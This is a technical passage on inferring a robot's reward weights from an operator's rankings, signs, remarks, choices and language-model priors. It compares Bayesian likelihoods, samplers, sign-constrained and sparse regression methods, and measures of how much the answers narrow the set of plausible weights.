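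In its basic form, this prior also assumes that knowing one feature matters reveals nothing about the others. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, agree that users care about only a few of many possible preferences, but find that these preferences are correlated. For example, people who want detailed explanations from a language model often want worked examples too. Their system learns such correlations from other users' complete profiles, then uses them to choose questions and to predict preferences it never asked about. Even with a simple linear model of the correlations, it did much better than a questioner trained end to end with reinforcement learning.

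**Rankings.** An importance ranking restricts any of these priors to weights that satisfy |w₁| ≥ |w₂| ≥ … ≥ |wₙ|. Flipping the sign of any weight doesn't affect this condition. If both signs were equally likely for every feature before the ranking, they still are afterwards, and every posterior mean is zero. For example, learning only that clearance matters most gives a robot no basis for choosing wide routes over narrow ones.

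The ranking does help it interpret later choices. If the operator picks A, which has more clearance but is worse on everything else, the choice is mainly evidence about the sign of clearance's weight, because that weight is the largest. A ranking can also strengthen an existing guess about a sign. Under a Gaussian prior centred on μ > 0, a weight of size m is exp(2μm/τ²) times as likely to be positive as negative, so the guess is most reliable for the highest-ranked features.

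### Treating the answer as evidence

A cut prior cannot recover from a wrong answer, because a weight vector with zero probability stays at zero whatever the operator does later. If the answers and choices contradict each other outright, as in the earlier example where the operator's answers ruled out the route they chose, there may be no posterior. *Preference Construction* (2025), which describes a Bayesian method for interviewing decision makers, avoids this by keeping some probability on preferences that contradict some of the answers.

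The designer can do the same with an importance answer by writing a likelihood for it. Suppose people report signs correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the designer initially thinks clearance is equally likely to be good or bad. After someone says "more clearance is good", the chance that its weight is negative falls to 5 per cent. A second, independent report that agrees would reduce this to 0.3 per cent, but the same person repeating the answer is not an independent report.

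For a full ranking of four attributes, a simple likelihood is

p(ranking | w) = (1 − ε) × [1 if w has this order, 0 if not] + ε/24.

With probability ε the operator's answer has nothing to do with their weights (they may have had the wrong ranges in mind), and all 24 rankings are then equally likely. Suppose ε is 20 per cent and the designer has not yet seen any choices. The probability that A is better than B is 6/11 if the ranking is informative and 1/6 if it isn't, so overall it is 0.8 × 6/11 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.47. The expected-value choice also changes from A to B once ε exceeds about 16 per cent. At 20 per cent, A leads by 0.029 on average if the ranking is informative and B leads by 0.150 if it isn't, so the weighted average favours B by 0.007.

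The next table combines these assumptions. The choice of B uses the 10 per cent error rate unless β is given.

| What the designer uses | Probability that A is better than B | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 0.17 | B by 0.150 |
| Signs and ranking | 0.55 | A by 0.029 |
| Signs, ranking, choice of B | 0.12 | B by 0.038 |
| Signs, ranking, choice of B with β = 10 | 0.36 | B by 0.015 |
| Signs, ranking with ε = 20% | 0.47 | B by 0.007 |
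| Signs, ranking with ε = 20%, choice of B | 0.09 | B by 0.083 |

In the last row, the choice of B also raises the designer's probability that the ranking is uninformative from 20 to 29 per cent, because B is a more likely choice in that case. A few more choices like this would remove most of the ranking's influence on the posterior, which cannot happen with a cut prior.

The weakness of this likelihood is that it treats all mistakes alike. A person who ranks two nearly equal attributes the wrong way round is making a likelier mistake than one who puts the least important attribute first. Since the swing procedure is a series of picks, the designer can use the choice model for each pick:

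p(the operator picks attribute i) = exp(κwᵢ) / Σ exp(κwⱼ),

where the sum covers the attributes still on the list and κ measures reliability. Multiplying the picks gives the likelihood of the ranking. With κ = 10 and true weights equal to the ROC weights, the operator puts clearance first 90 per cent of the time but gets the whole order right only 44 per cent of the time. The model therefore trusts the top of the ranking much more than the bottom, which seems realistic, but somebody has to estimate κ from data.

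### Sampling from the posterior

With more than a few features or choices, the designer has to represent the posterior by random draws. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws weights from the full prior and discards those that don't fit the answers. It is exact, but it fails when few draws fit. Only one draw in 24 has the stated order when there are four features, and one in 3.6 million when there are ten. If the answers give a complete ranking and the prior treats all the features alike, the designer can avoid this problem by sorting each draw into the stated order, as in SMAA, and then attaching the stated signs.

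A choice can change how much each draw counts instead of causing some draws to be rejected. If the operator picks B over A, each draw from the ranked weight set counts 0.9 if it makes B better and 0.1 if it makes A better. With this uneven weighting, 10,000 draws are about as informative as 5,750 equally weighted ones. After dozens of choices between different pairs, nearly all the weight may fall on a handful of draws, too few for the method to work.

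Gibbs sampling updates one weight at a time, holding the others fixed. It suits a Gaussian prior because, with the signs and order known, the new w₂ is easy to draw from a one-dimensional Gaussian cut off at w₃ and w₁. The distribution keeps this form if the observations have Gaussian noise, but Boltzmann choices need extra steps. It slows down when the weights are highly correlated or when a long ranking leaves each weight little room between its neighbours. If the weights must sum to one, it can't move at all, since no weight can change alone.

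Hit-and-run, which moves along random lines through the weight set, can keep that sum fixed. Tervonen and colleagues used it because efficient samplers existed for complete rankings but not for mixtures of answers such as imprecise ratios. To sample a non-uniform posterior, the designer draws the next point along the line in proportion to the posterior density rather than uniformly. Measuring the correlation between draws several steps apart can help check whether the sampler has run long enough.

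Hit-and-run has trouble with sets that come in separate pieces. If the operator says that clearance matters a lot but not in which direction, large positive and large negative weights are both possible, with a gap between them. A version that stops at the nearest boundary never crosses the gap, so all its samples have the sign it started with, and that sign would look certain. Hit-and-run also never lands on a weight of exactly zero, so spike-and-slab priors need a sampler that also switches features on and off. With 20 features there are about a million on/off combinations, and the sampler can get stuck when two correlated features explain the choices equally well.

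### Inferring weights from what people say

So far the operator has answered preset questions. In ordinary speech, a person might say "blue is good" or just "good job", and the designer needs a likelihood for such remarks too.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat such remarks as noisy measurements of the weights. Their model extracts a sentiment score ζ from each remark and a vector f of the features it refers to, and assumes that

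ζ = f·w + Gaussian noise.

For "The light-blue squares are high valued", f picks out blue squares and ζ is +13. For "good job", f contains the features of whatever the learner has just done, and for "top left would have been better", it contains the features of the objects in that corner. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian and has a simple formula. Each weight started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the noise variance was 0.5, so the remark about blue squares moves their weight to a mean of 13 × 25/25.5 = 12.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. This is far more precise than the remark itself, because "high valued" supports a positive weight, but the figure of 13 comes from a sentiment program. The researchers multiplied the program's output by 30, a factor they tuned along with the noise.

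They tested the model in a game where a learner has eight seconds to collect coloured shapes of unknown value, and a teacher who knows the values then sends messages. Among 104 pairs of people, teachers gave praise or criticism in 63 per cent of rounds, described features in 34 per cent and said what the learner should have done in 6 per cent. The researchers then paired 148 new teachers with artificial learners. Over ten rounds, the model averaged 34.7 per cent of the highest possible score and a neural network trained on the earlier games averaged 35.0 per cent. Human learners, who had the extra help of seeing their scores, averaged 44.3 per cent.

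A "pragmatic" version scored 42.8 per cent. It assumed that a feature mentioned without any sentiment is good and that features the teacher doesn't mention are not worth pursuing. The gain was largest for descriptions, where the score in a separate test rose from 40.6 to 58.2 per cent. The second assumption gives every unmentioned feature a strongly negative observation. This makes sense when collecting one kind of object leaves less time for the others, but a robot that applied it to "more clearance is good" would infer that its operator dislikes speed.

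A later study derives such inferences from a model of the speaker. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, had people advise tourists on picking mushrooms whose value depended on colour and pattern. Advisers could name a mushroom to pick (an instruction) or state a feature's value, such as "blue is −2" (a description). A literal listener treats a description as a hard restriction and rules out every weight vector that disagrees with it. A pragmatic listener treats the remark as evidence, using the likelihood

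p(remark | w) ∝ exp(β × benefit of the remark to the listener if the weights are w).

The benefit is the listener's expected reward after hearing the remark, averaged over the mushroom patch in view and any later ones. Sumers, Hawkins and Ho (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, describe this as using speech to design the listener's reward. The number of patches matters because a speaker thinking only of the present one may say things that don't generalise. The pragmatic listener can infer this number along with the weights.

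Using 2,772 remarks by 99 people, the literal listener earned 0.79 per choice in future patches. The pragmatic listener that inferred the number of patches earned 0.94, slightly more than one that was given the number (0.93). Two versions that assumed a fixed number earned 0.83 and 0.91. When the learners then learned from experience, their total regret after 25 choices was 12.1 without advice, 10.2 with the literal reading, and 9.6 with the pragmatic one.

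Most of the pragmatic gain came from instructions rather than descriptions. The model also predicted that speakers would exaggerate when exaggerating would help, but people often preferred the true value. A designer who collects importance answers may therefore lose little by reading them literally.

In the delivery-route example, reading the operator's remark pragmatically can add a lot. If the designer already knows that all four weights are non-negative, "more clearance is good" adds nothing when read literally, and the probability that A is better than B stays at 0.17. If the designer also assumes that the operator would only have mentioned the attribute that matters most to them, the remark raises this probability to 0.64. But that increase is unjustified if the operator was only talking about that moment, for example because the robot had just brushed past someone.

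### Signs and relevance from a language model

When the operator has said little or nothing, a designer can ask a language model which features matter and in which direction. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested this on regression coefficients. These play the same role as feature weights, but they predict outcomes such as house prices instead of describing one person's wishes. Zou and Liu asked the model for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. To rule out memorised answers, they made up three problems from formulas in physics and economics and gave the model only the setting and the ranges of the variables. The model's means had the right sign for every relevant variable and were exactly zero for every irrelevant one, but the sizes of the nonzero means were far off.

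Signs were less reliable on real data. On six public datasets chosen by a fixed rule, the signs matched those from a regression on the full data for 50 to 88 per cent of the features. One reason is that the model's signs tend to reflect how a feature relates to the outcome overall, not its effect with the other features held fixed. In a building where the fast corridors are crowded, operators might complain more about fast trips than slow ones, even though they like speed when clearance is the same. A prior based on the overall pattern would give speed the wrong sign.

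*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar split between relevance and weighting. A language model wrote a reward function for a simulated walking robot. It picked the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height) but combined them so that the robot earned reward for not walking. The robot learned more slowly with this reward as its prior than with a simple reward for keeping its torso upright. On another set of tasks, though, the language model's reward was the best of the three priors tested.

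*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model only to judge relevance. A robot arm hands over a mug near a person, a laptop and a table, and the state consists of 19 numbers. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of these numbers matter. The training objective then includes a penalty whenever changing a supposedly irrelevant number changes the learned reward. This works like a prior that favours ignoring those numbers, but the demonstrations can overrule it. Setting the numbers to zero would instead be a hard restriction that the demonstrations could not overrule.

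In simulation, with weights of +1, −1 or 0 on five features, the penalty did at least as well as using the instruction only as an input to the reward network. The input-only method needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Setting numbers to zero also worked well when the marks were correct, but did poorly with GPT-4o's marks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. For clear instructions about a single feature, GPT-4o marked every number that mattered, and 79 per cent of the numbers it marked mattered. For vague instructions such as "stay away", it missed 9 per cent of the numbers that mattered, and only 53 per cent of the numbers it marked mattered. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the penalty reduced regret by 45 per cent with GPT-4o's marks and by 59 per cent with correct ones.

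In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) also ask for trade-offs. The language model estimates how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. The researchers convert such answers into the mean of a Gaussian prior, with the same spread for every weight, and update it with the traveller's choices, assuming Boltzmann noise. Before any choices were observed, this prior predicted decisions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than one centred on zero, across seven datasets with 100 test users each. On three of the datasets, the advantage disappeared after one observed choice. The prior's probabilities were about as good as those from a survey of 6 to 40 people.

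Part of the gain may have come from the signs of the weights alone. The prompt specified which attributes people dislike, such as cost and travel time, while the prior centred on zero didn't encode that a higher price is bad. A prior with those signs but no information about trade-offs would have been a fairer comparison. On most datasets, adding personal details such as age and income also made little difference to how many survey respondents the prior could replace, so the prior mostly describes a typical user rather than the specific user.

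Both studies found that designers shouldn't use the model's stated uncertainty as the spread of the prior. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the stated ranges about 16-fold before learning from choices was as fast as with their fixed spread. In Zou and Liu's tests, intervals meant to contain 95 per cent of the true coefficients contained from 10 to 100 per cent of them.

Asking repeatedly doesn't help much either. *AutoElicit* (2024), an earlier method that asks a language model to play a domain expert, combines answers to many rephrasings of the same question. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrasings and models from two companies, and that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. A designer who treats 20 matching answers as independent evidence will become nearly certain of a sign that may be wrong.

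A safer approach is to mix the language model's prior with a vague one, as with the operator's possibly uninformative ranking, and use the data to update the weight on each. Zou and Liu compared such a mixture with a rule that uses the language model's prior either fully or not at all. Across 18 public datasets, the language model's prior means improved predictions on six and made them more than 5 per cent worse on four. The all-or-nothing rule used the model's prior on two of those four. Its error was up to 13.9 per cent above that of the best available prior, compared with at most 7.5 per cent for the mixture.

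## What known signs and assumed sparsity gain, and what a wrong assumption costs

A designer who has listed the features of a reward may believe that they all affect it in known directions, or that most of them have no effect. Either belief can make up for a shortage of data. But the two beliefs call for different estimation methods, which can lead the robot to take different routes.

### What each belief does to the estimates

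Suppose the operator rates a few whole trips, and the designer fits the weights w by least squares, minimizing the sum of squared errors. With so few ratings, the fitted weights partly reflect noise. The designer can reduce the noise's effect by restricting the weights' signs or by adding a penalty λP(w) to the sum, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

| Method | Penalty P(w) | Restriction | Belief |
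|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative least squares | none | every wᵢ ≥ 0 | known directions |
| STEW | sum of (wᵢ − wⱼ)² over all pairs | none | known directions, similar weights |
| Lasso | sum of \|wᵢ\| | none | few features matter |
| Non-negative Lasso | sum of wᵢ | every wᵢ ≥ 0 | few features matter, in known directions |
| Ridge regression | sum of wᵢ² | none | small weights of either sign |

Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) introduced STEW (shrinkage toward equal weights) in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*. To use it, the designer must first "direct" the features by recoding each one so that higher values are better.

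The methods are easiest to compare when the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. In that case, ridge multiplies every estimate by the same factor, and STEW moves each estimate the same fraction of the way towards the average of all the estimates. The Lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each estimate and stops at zero. In the next table, the ratings alone give smoothness a negative weight, although the operator likes a smooth ride.

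| Method | Clearance, speed, energy, smoothness | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, −0.20 | A |
| Ridge, factor of one half | 0.35, 0.15, 0.10, −0.10 | A |
| Non-negative | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0 | A |
| Lasso, subtracting 0.25 | 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0 | A |
| STEW, halfway to the average | 0.475, 0.275, 0.225, 0.025 | B |

Ridge can't change the choice in this setting, because it preserves the ratios between the weights. Strengthening the Lasso penalty leaves clearance as the only feature with any weight, which favours A. Strengthening STEW makes all the weights equal, which favours B. When data are scarce, the designer's belief about the weights can therefore determine whether A or B is chosen.

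### Why known directions help

Lichtenberg and Şimşek explain STEW's advantage by comparing what the penalties lead to when λ is very large. Ridge and the Lasso then set every weight to zero, while STEW gives all the features one common weight, which it estimates from the data. For p uncorrelated, equally scaled features, their theorem gives the difference in expected squared error as

error(all zero) − error(all equal) = p·w̄² − σ²,

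where w̄ is the average true weight and σ² is the noise variance. Setting every weight to zero leaves a squared bias equal to the sum of the wᵢ². Equal weights centre on w̄, so their squared bias is the sum of (wᵢ − w̄)², which is smaller by p·w̄². Estimating the common weight from noisy data adds σ².

Directing the features makes the average weight w̄ larger, because positive and negative weights no longer cancel. With raw measurements, the robot's true weights might be (0.55, −0.25, −0.15, −0.05), which average 0.025. Equal weights reduce the squared bias only from 0.39 to 0.3875. After the designer reverses the last three features, the average is 0.25 and the squared bias falls to 0.14. Ridge and the Lasso do not benefit from the reversal, because their penalties ignore signs.

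### Simulations and real data

Lichtenberg and Şimşek tested whether the theorem carries over to STEW at ordinary penalty strengths. They drew 20 positive weights per problem, evenly spread between 2 and 8, and tuned each method's penalty by cross-validation, which checks predictions on data left out of the fit. STEW predicted best with small samples and matched ridge and the Lasso with large ones. Its lead over the non-negative Lasso shrank when the weights varied more, but it still predicted better when they ranged from 0 to 10.

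Enough sparsity reverses the result. With 200 features, STEW did best over much of the range of sample sizes when half the weights were zero and the rest were between 1 and 3. When 90 per cent were zero, the Lasso and the non-negative Lasso did better over much of the range. By the theorem, equal weights remove about 46 per cent of the squared bias when half the weights are zero, 28 per cent when 70 per cent are, and only 9 per cent when 90 per cent are, which may explain the reversal.

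One of the simulations seems too favourable to STEW. The true weights followed a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and STEW beat ridge at every sample size. But with weights and noise like these, ridge with the right λ is the posterior mean, so no method can have a lower average squared error. STEW's lower error must come from how the penalties were tuned or implemented. Ridge's error at small sample sizes was almost entirely bias, which suggests that its penalty was too strong. I would not rely on the size of STEW's lead over ridge in the other simulations.

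The results on real data were more modest. In one of 13 data sets, the task was to predict the rent per square metre of 2,053 apartments from ten features, such as warm water and year of construction. Lichtenberg and Şimşek used intuition to decide whether each feature would raise or lower the rent. STEW clearly beat the non-negative Lasso and the elastic net (a mixture of ridge and the Lasso) at every sample size, but equal weights did even better.

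The researchers could not guess most of the directions for a data set on diabetes, so they imitated an expert by running a Lasso on all the data, dropping the features it set to zero and taking the signs of the rest. Across the 13 data sets, equal weights did best with very few observations, STEW did best with small to medium samples, and the methods that tune their penalties did equally well with large ones. STEW beat both the elastic net and the non-negative Lasso on five data sets and was comparable on the other eight. Because the data used to imitate the expert included the test data, these results are probably better than a real expert would achieve.

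### Tetris after three training samples

The Tetris experiment is closer to reward learning, because the program learned from choices instead of ratings. It simulated seven ten-move continuations of each possible placement of a piece and chose the placement with the best average result. It then refitted the weights of eight features to its recent choices, using a model with the same form as Boltzmann noise. The features' directions came from the weights of an existing Tetris program.

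With the STEW penalty, the mean score passed 1,000 lines after three such choices. The versions with ridge, non-negative weights or no penalty needed considerably more samples to play as well. After 100 choices, the mean score was about 4,800 lines.

Each of the three samples contained more information than an operator's answer would, because it was a choice among up to 34 placements based on as many as 2,380 simulated moves. All the versions removed dominated placements before choosing, so known directions helped even those that did not use them in the penalty.

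### When a sign is wrong or missing

Meinshausen's *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (2012) and Slawski and Hein's *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) show that correct sign constraints can prevent overfitting without a regularization penalty, even with many features and few observations. A typical overfitted model gives one feature a large positive weight and a similar feature a large negative one, so that they nearly cancel. Requiring non-negative weights rules this out. It offers less protection when two desirable features move in opposite directions, as clearance and speed often do, because two large positive weights can then cancel.

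More data can't correct a wrong sign constraint, just as it can't correct a cut prior. STEW only pulls the weights towards each other, and the data can outweigh that pull. When Lichtenberg and Şimşek drew weights evenly between −1 and 1, so that the features had no common direction, the non-negative Lasso did considerably worse than ridge and the Lasso, but STEW did not. On the real data, they also estimated each direction from the training set. STEW then lost its advantage but did no worse than the elastic net.

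Signs estimated from one feature at a time, like those from a language model, may reverse once the other features are held fixed. Suppose clearance has a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.2, both on standardised scales with correlation r. The slope of the ratings on speed alone is 0.2 + 0.6r, which is negative when r is below −1/3. Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, prove that the two sets of signs always agree if no two desirable features are negatively correlated. But after an analyst removes dominated options, desirable features tend to be negatively correlated among the options that remain, as they were among Stillwell and Edwards's cars.

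Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless recommend using these single-feature signs as constraints. In their method, uniLasso, each feature's weight either has the sign the feature has on its own or is zero. In a test on the prices of 205 cars, the ordinary Lasso kept 14 features, half of them with reversed signs. UniLasso kept five, and over repeated splits of the data the two methods had similar test errors. A model with reversed signs may therefore be one of several that fit the data about equally well.

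They also give an example where uniLasso fails. The true weights are 1 and −0.5, and the second feature equals the first plus noise of the same variance. UniLasso's test error is about twice the Lasso's. Losing the second feature would be expected to have this effect, since the best possible squared error is 0.25 with it and 0.50 without it. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the second feature's slope on its own as positive, but with these numbers it is zero, so chance determines its sign in any sample.

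### Constraints on real people's choices

Market researchers have tested sign and order constraints on people's actual choices. In conjoint analysis, people rate or choose between product descriptions, and researchers estimate how much value each level of each attribute adds. In *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies*, Allenby, Arora and Ginter (1995) built known orders, such as people's preference for paying less for the same product, into a Bayesian model, which improved its predictions.

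Johnson (2000), in *Monotonicity Constraints in Choice-Based Conjoint with Hierarchical Bayes*, measured the gain for 352 people choosing televisions and 326 choosing computers. Without constraints, the estimates for televisions put neighbouring levels in the wrong order 13 to 24 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. The table compares several ways of correcting this. "Tying" gives two levels the same value when they are in the wrong order. The draws are samples from the posterior.

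| Method | TVs: choices predicted (%) | TVs: error in shares | Computers: choices predicted (%) | Computers: error in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 65.5 | 3.22 | 65.9 | 5.97 |
| Discarding draws in the wrong order | 63.9 | 3.65 | 65.5 | 5.31 |
| Tying within each draw, after estimation | 66.4 | 3.31 | 67.6 | 5.42 |
| Tying during estimation | 66.5 | 3.19 | 66.9 | 5.50 |

Tying improved predictions of individual choices by 1 to 2 percentage points. Discarding draws did worse than using no constraints, probably because it left too few draws, an average of 1,543 out of 10,000 per person for televisions. The model also used other people's answers to estimate each person's preferences, which may have left less for the constraints to correct.

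Constraints did not reliably improve predictions of each product's share of all choices. Johnson cites Wittink's explanation that constraints reduce random error but add bias. Random errors largely cancel in a total over many people, but bias doesn't. Suppose nobody cares about picture-in-picture, and the estimates of its value scatter around zero with standard deviation s. Replacing the negative estimates with zero raises the average to 0.4s, so the feature seems to matter. A designer fitting one operator's reward may accept this bias in return for less noise, but one studying what operators want in general should be more careful.

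How the analyst imposes a correct order matters less, provided the method doesn't discard most of the draws. In *Summary of Van Horn's Comparison of Utility Constraint Methods for CBC*, Orme (2024) reports that tying during estimation and six newer methods predicted about equally well when researchers constrained the order of five price levels. Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which sells the tying method and commissioned the comparison. The company's customers used constraints in 30 per cent of their choice studies.

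### Sparse rewards

The belief that few things matter entered reward learning at the start. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had to choose among the many rewards that make an expert's behaviour optimal, including a reward that is the same everywhere. They chose the reward that maximises

(the expert's advantage over the next-best action, summed over states) − λ × (the sum of |r(s)| over states),

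subject to the expert's actions being optimal and every r(s) lying between fixed bounds. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. This is a different assumption from having few important features. A robot that cares only about clearance has one important feature, but its reward may be non-zero in every corridor.

If the penalty is too strong, the recovered reward is zero everywhere. Doubling a reward doubles both its advantage and its penalty, so when the penalty outweighs the advantage for every possible reward, zero is the best choice. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the value of λ at which this happens and suggest searching just below it for the simplest reward that still explains something. In a grid of 256 cells, with λ set by hand, the recovered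 reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one and led to the same action in 94 per cent of cells. They also note that the method is likely to return zero when the expert pursues several conflicting goals in turn, so a zero reward can mean that the demonstrations don't fit a single goal.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest features that can explain a reward that changes over time. They put the reward at each time step into one column of a matrix and minimise the matrix's rank, which here means the number of linearly independent columns, not an order of importance. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead, much as Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the number of non-zero weights.

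In a 5 × 5 grid where an agent's interest shifted between home and water, the method recovered both features. The learned reward also worked in a grid with new barriers. Behaviour based on the true reward had a log-likelihood of −1.25 under both the policy from the learned reward and the policy from the true reward, compared with −1.32 and −1.35 for two earlier methods.

However, the rank can be low even when many attributes matter. If the operator's priorities never change, all the columns are the same and the rank is one, even if the reward depends on all four attributes. The features the method finds may also be mixtures of the true ones. Shehab and colleagues aligned them with the true features before comparing the two, which a designer who doesn't know the true features can't do.

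In another of their experiments, assuming simplicity hid real structure. They looked for the reward with the fewest changes over time, and the true reward changed five times. With 200,000 demonstrated trajectories, the method found 1.1 changes on average. It needed 8 million to find all five, because with less data a simpler reward was still consistent with what the agent did.

### Relevance masks as a selective penalty

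Hwang and colleagues use a language model's relevance marks, called a mask, to penalise only the features thought irrelevant. The penalty is

λ × the sum over unmarked numbers j of |r(state with j changed) − r(state)|,

where the change is a random amount between 0 and 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, changing number j alters it by |wⱼ| times that amount, or ½|wⱼ| on average. For a linear reward, the mask therefore amounts to a Lasso penalty on only the features marked irrelevant.

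Vague instructions lead to more mistakes in the mask, so Hwang and colleagues also have a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path. If someone says "stay away" while steering around the table, the model should conclude that they mean the table. The model's clarified instructions included the right one 76 per cent of the time. Clarification raised the share of marked numbers that mattered from 53 to 71 per cent, but the share of relevant numbers missed also rose, from 9 to 12 per cent. On preferences the system had not trained on, the clarified instructions improved all three methods the researchers compared.

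### Finding a wrong sign or a dropped feature

The simplest way to check the assumption is to fit the model with and without it and compare the errors on held-out data. In Chatterjee and colleagues' example where uniLasso fails, the user would be able to spot the problem from the high cross-validation error. They also propose a repair called polishing, which fits an ordinary Lasso to the errors that uniLasso leaves and adds the resulting weights to the original ones. Polishing can restore a dropped feature or reverse a sign, and it worked reasonably well in that example.

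The errors can also show which assumption is wrong. When the data are choices, the designer compares each feature's average over the routes the operator picked with the average the fitted model predicts. Suppose the designer dropped smoothness, and the model rates the two routes in each of 50 pairs as equally good. If the operator picks the smoother route 35 times, smoothness probably matters, because chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1 per cent of the time. If the designer instead required smoothness to count positively and the operator picks the rougher route 35 times, the sign is probably wrong. This works only if smoothness varies separately from the other features. If the smoother route always has more clearance too, the weight on clearance can account for the operator's choices.

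Draws from an unconstrained posterior provide a similar check. For televisions, Johnson constrained the order of four prices, three screen sizes and three levels of sound quality. These levels can be ordered in 4! × 3! × 3! = 864 ways, so uninformative draws would satisfy the constraints about 12 times in 10,000. For 13 people, no draw satisfied them, so their choices seem to conflict with at least one assumed order. Johnson acknowledges that some people could want a smaller screen.

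Testing whether a learned model is consistent with an assumption can't show that the assumption is right. Hwang and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant numbers on the real robot and found that the learned reward changed less than with other methods. If a relevant number had been marked irrelevant, the same insensitivity would have been a fault. To test the assumption itself, the designer can show the operator two trips that differ only in the feature in question. A clear preference gives the sign of its weight, and indifference over the feature's full range supports dropping it.

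## How far the answers narrow the set of reward functions

Once the operator's answers have passed these checks, the designer has to decide whether they are enough, which requires measuring how much they have narrowed the set of plausible weights. Several measures exist, and the same answer can narrow the set a lot by one measure and hardly at all by another.

### Volume and bits

The simplest measure is the share of weight vectors that still fit the answers. Taking log₂(1/share) converts it to bits, so an answer that halves the set carries one bit.

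Each weight's sign halves the set of possible directions, so n signs leave 1/2ⁿ of the sphere. If the weights are already known to be non-negative and sum to one, a full ranking leaves 1/n! of the simplex, because the n! orders divide it into parts of the same shape and size. Naming only the most important attribute leaves 1/n. For four attributes, the signs provide 4 bits of information, the ranking 4.58 and the most important attribute 2. The signs and the ranking together provide 8.58 bits, leaving 1/384 of the sphere.

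The figures for rankings are the same under any distribution that treats the attributes alike, but the figures for statements about amounts depend on the distribution. Suppose the operator has ranked clearance first and now adds that it carries at least half of the total weight. If all weight vectors are equally likely, this is true of half the ranked weight set, so the answer carries 1 bit. If instead clearance is rated at 100 points and the other three ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the statement is true only when those three total no more than 100. The chance of that is 1/6, so the same answer carries 2.58 bits.

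Mistakes also reduce the information. If both signs were equally likely beforehand and people report the right one with probability p, a report carries on average

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

An answer that is wrong 10 per cent of the time carries 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable answer. A ranking of four attributes with a 20 per cent chance of being uninformative carries 3.01 bits instead of 4.58.

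### Spread and worst case

Excluding distant weight vectors rather than nearby ones does not reduce the volume any further, but it reduces the total variance more, because the total variance is the average squared distance between a weight vector and the mean of the set.

If all weight vectors on the simplex are equally likely, each wᵢ² averages 2/(n(n+1)), so the sum of the squares averages 2/(n+1). Each weight averages 1/n. Subtracting the squares of these means leaves a total variance of

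2/(n+1) − 1/n = (n − 1)/(n(n+1)).

A ranking puts the weights in order without changing the sum of their squares, but their means become the ROC weights. Squaring the ROC formula gives products of the form 1/(jk). Each pair j, k occurs in the first min(j,k) weights and so contributes 1/max(j,k) in total. Since a number m is the larger of the two in 2m − 1 pairs, the squared ROC weights sum to (2n − Hₙ)/n², where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The variance left after the ranking is then

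2/(n+1) − (2n − Hₙ)/n² = ((n+1)Hₙ − 2n)/(n²(n+1)).

It falls by 80 per cent with four attributes, from 0.150 to 0.030, and by 86 per cent with ten, from 0.082 to 0.011.

A cautious designer may care more about the diameter, the longest distance between two weight vectors that both fit the answers. The simplex has diameter √2, the distance between any two of its corners. In the ranked weight set, corners j and k are √|1/j − 1/k| apart, so the diameter is √(1 − 1/n), the distance between putting all the weight on clearance and weighting all n attributes equally.

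| Answer | Attributes | Bits | Variance removed | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 10 | 0 | 0% | 1.41 |
| Most important | 4 | 2.00 | 65% | 0.87 |
| Full ranking | 4 | 4.58 | 80% | 0.87 |
| Most important | 10 | 3.32 | 51% | 0.95 |
| Full ranking | 10 | 21.79 | 86% | 0.95 |

With four attributes, naming the most important one gives less than half as many bits as a full ranking but reduces variance about four fifths as much. Both answers reduce the diameter of the set equally. The rest of the ranking mostly orders the smaller weights, which matter as much as large ones when counting bits but less when measuring distance. A ranking of ten attributes gives more bits and reduces variance more than a ranking of four, but it reduces the diameter less.

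Similarly, when the weights lie on the sphere, learning their signs gives 4 bits with four features and 10 bits with ten, but the share of the variance it removes falls from 72 to 67 per cent.

Even after a full ranking of n attributes, the top weight can lie anywhere from 1/n to 1. With four attributes, it accounts for 56 per cent of the remaining variance in the weights, so it is natural to ask about it next.

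### Answers that leave no volume

Volume is not a useful measure of how much a sparsity claim narrows the set of reward functions. The weight vectors with only three non-zero weights out of 20 have zero volume on the sphere, just as a line has zero area. Measured by volume, "only three features matter" would therefore provide infinitely many bits of information, even though it leaves open which three.

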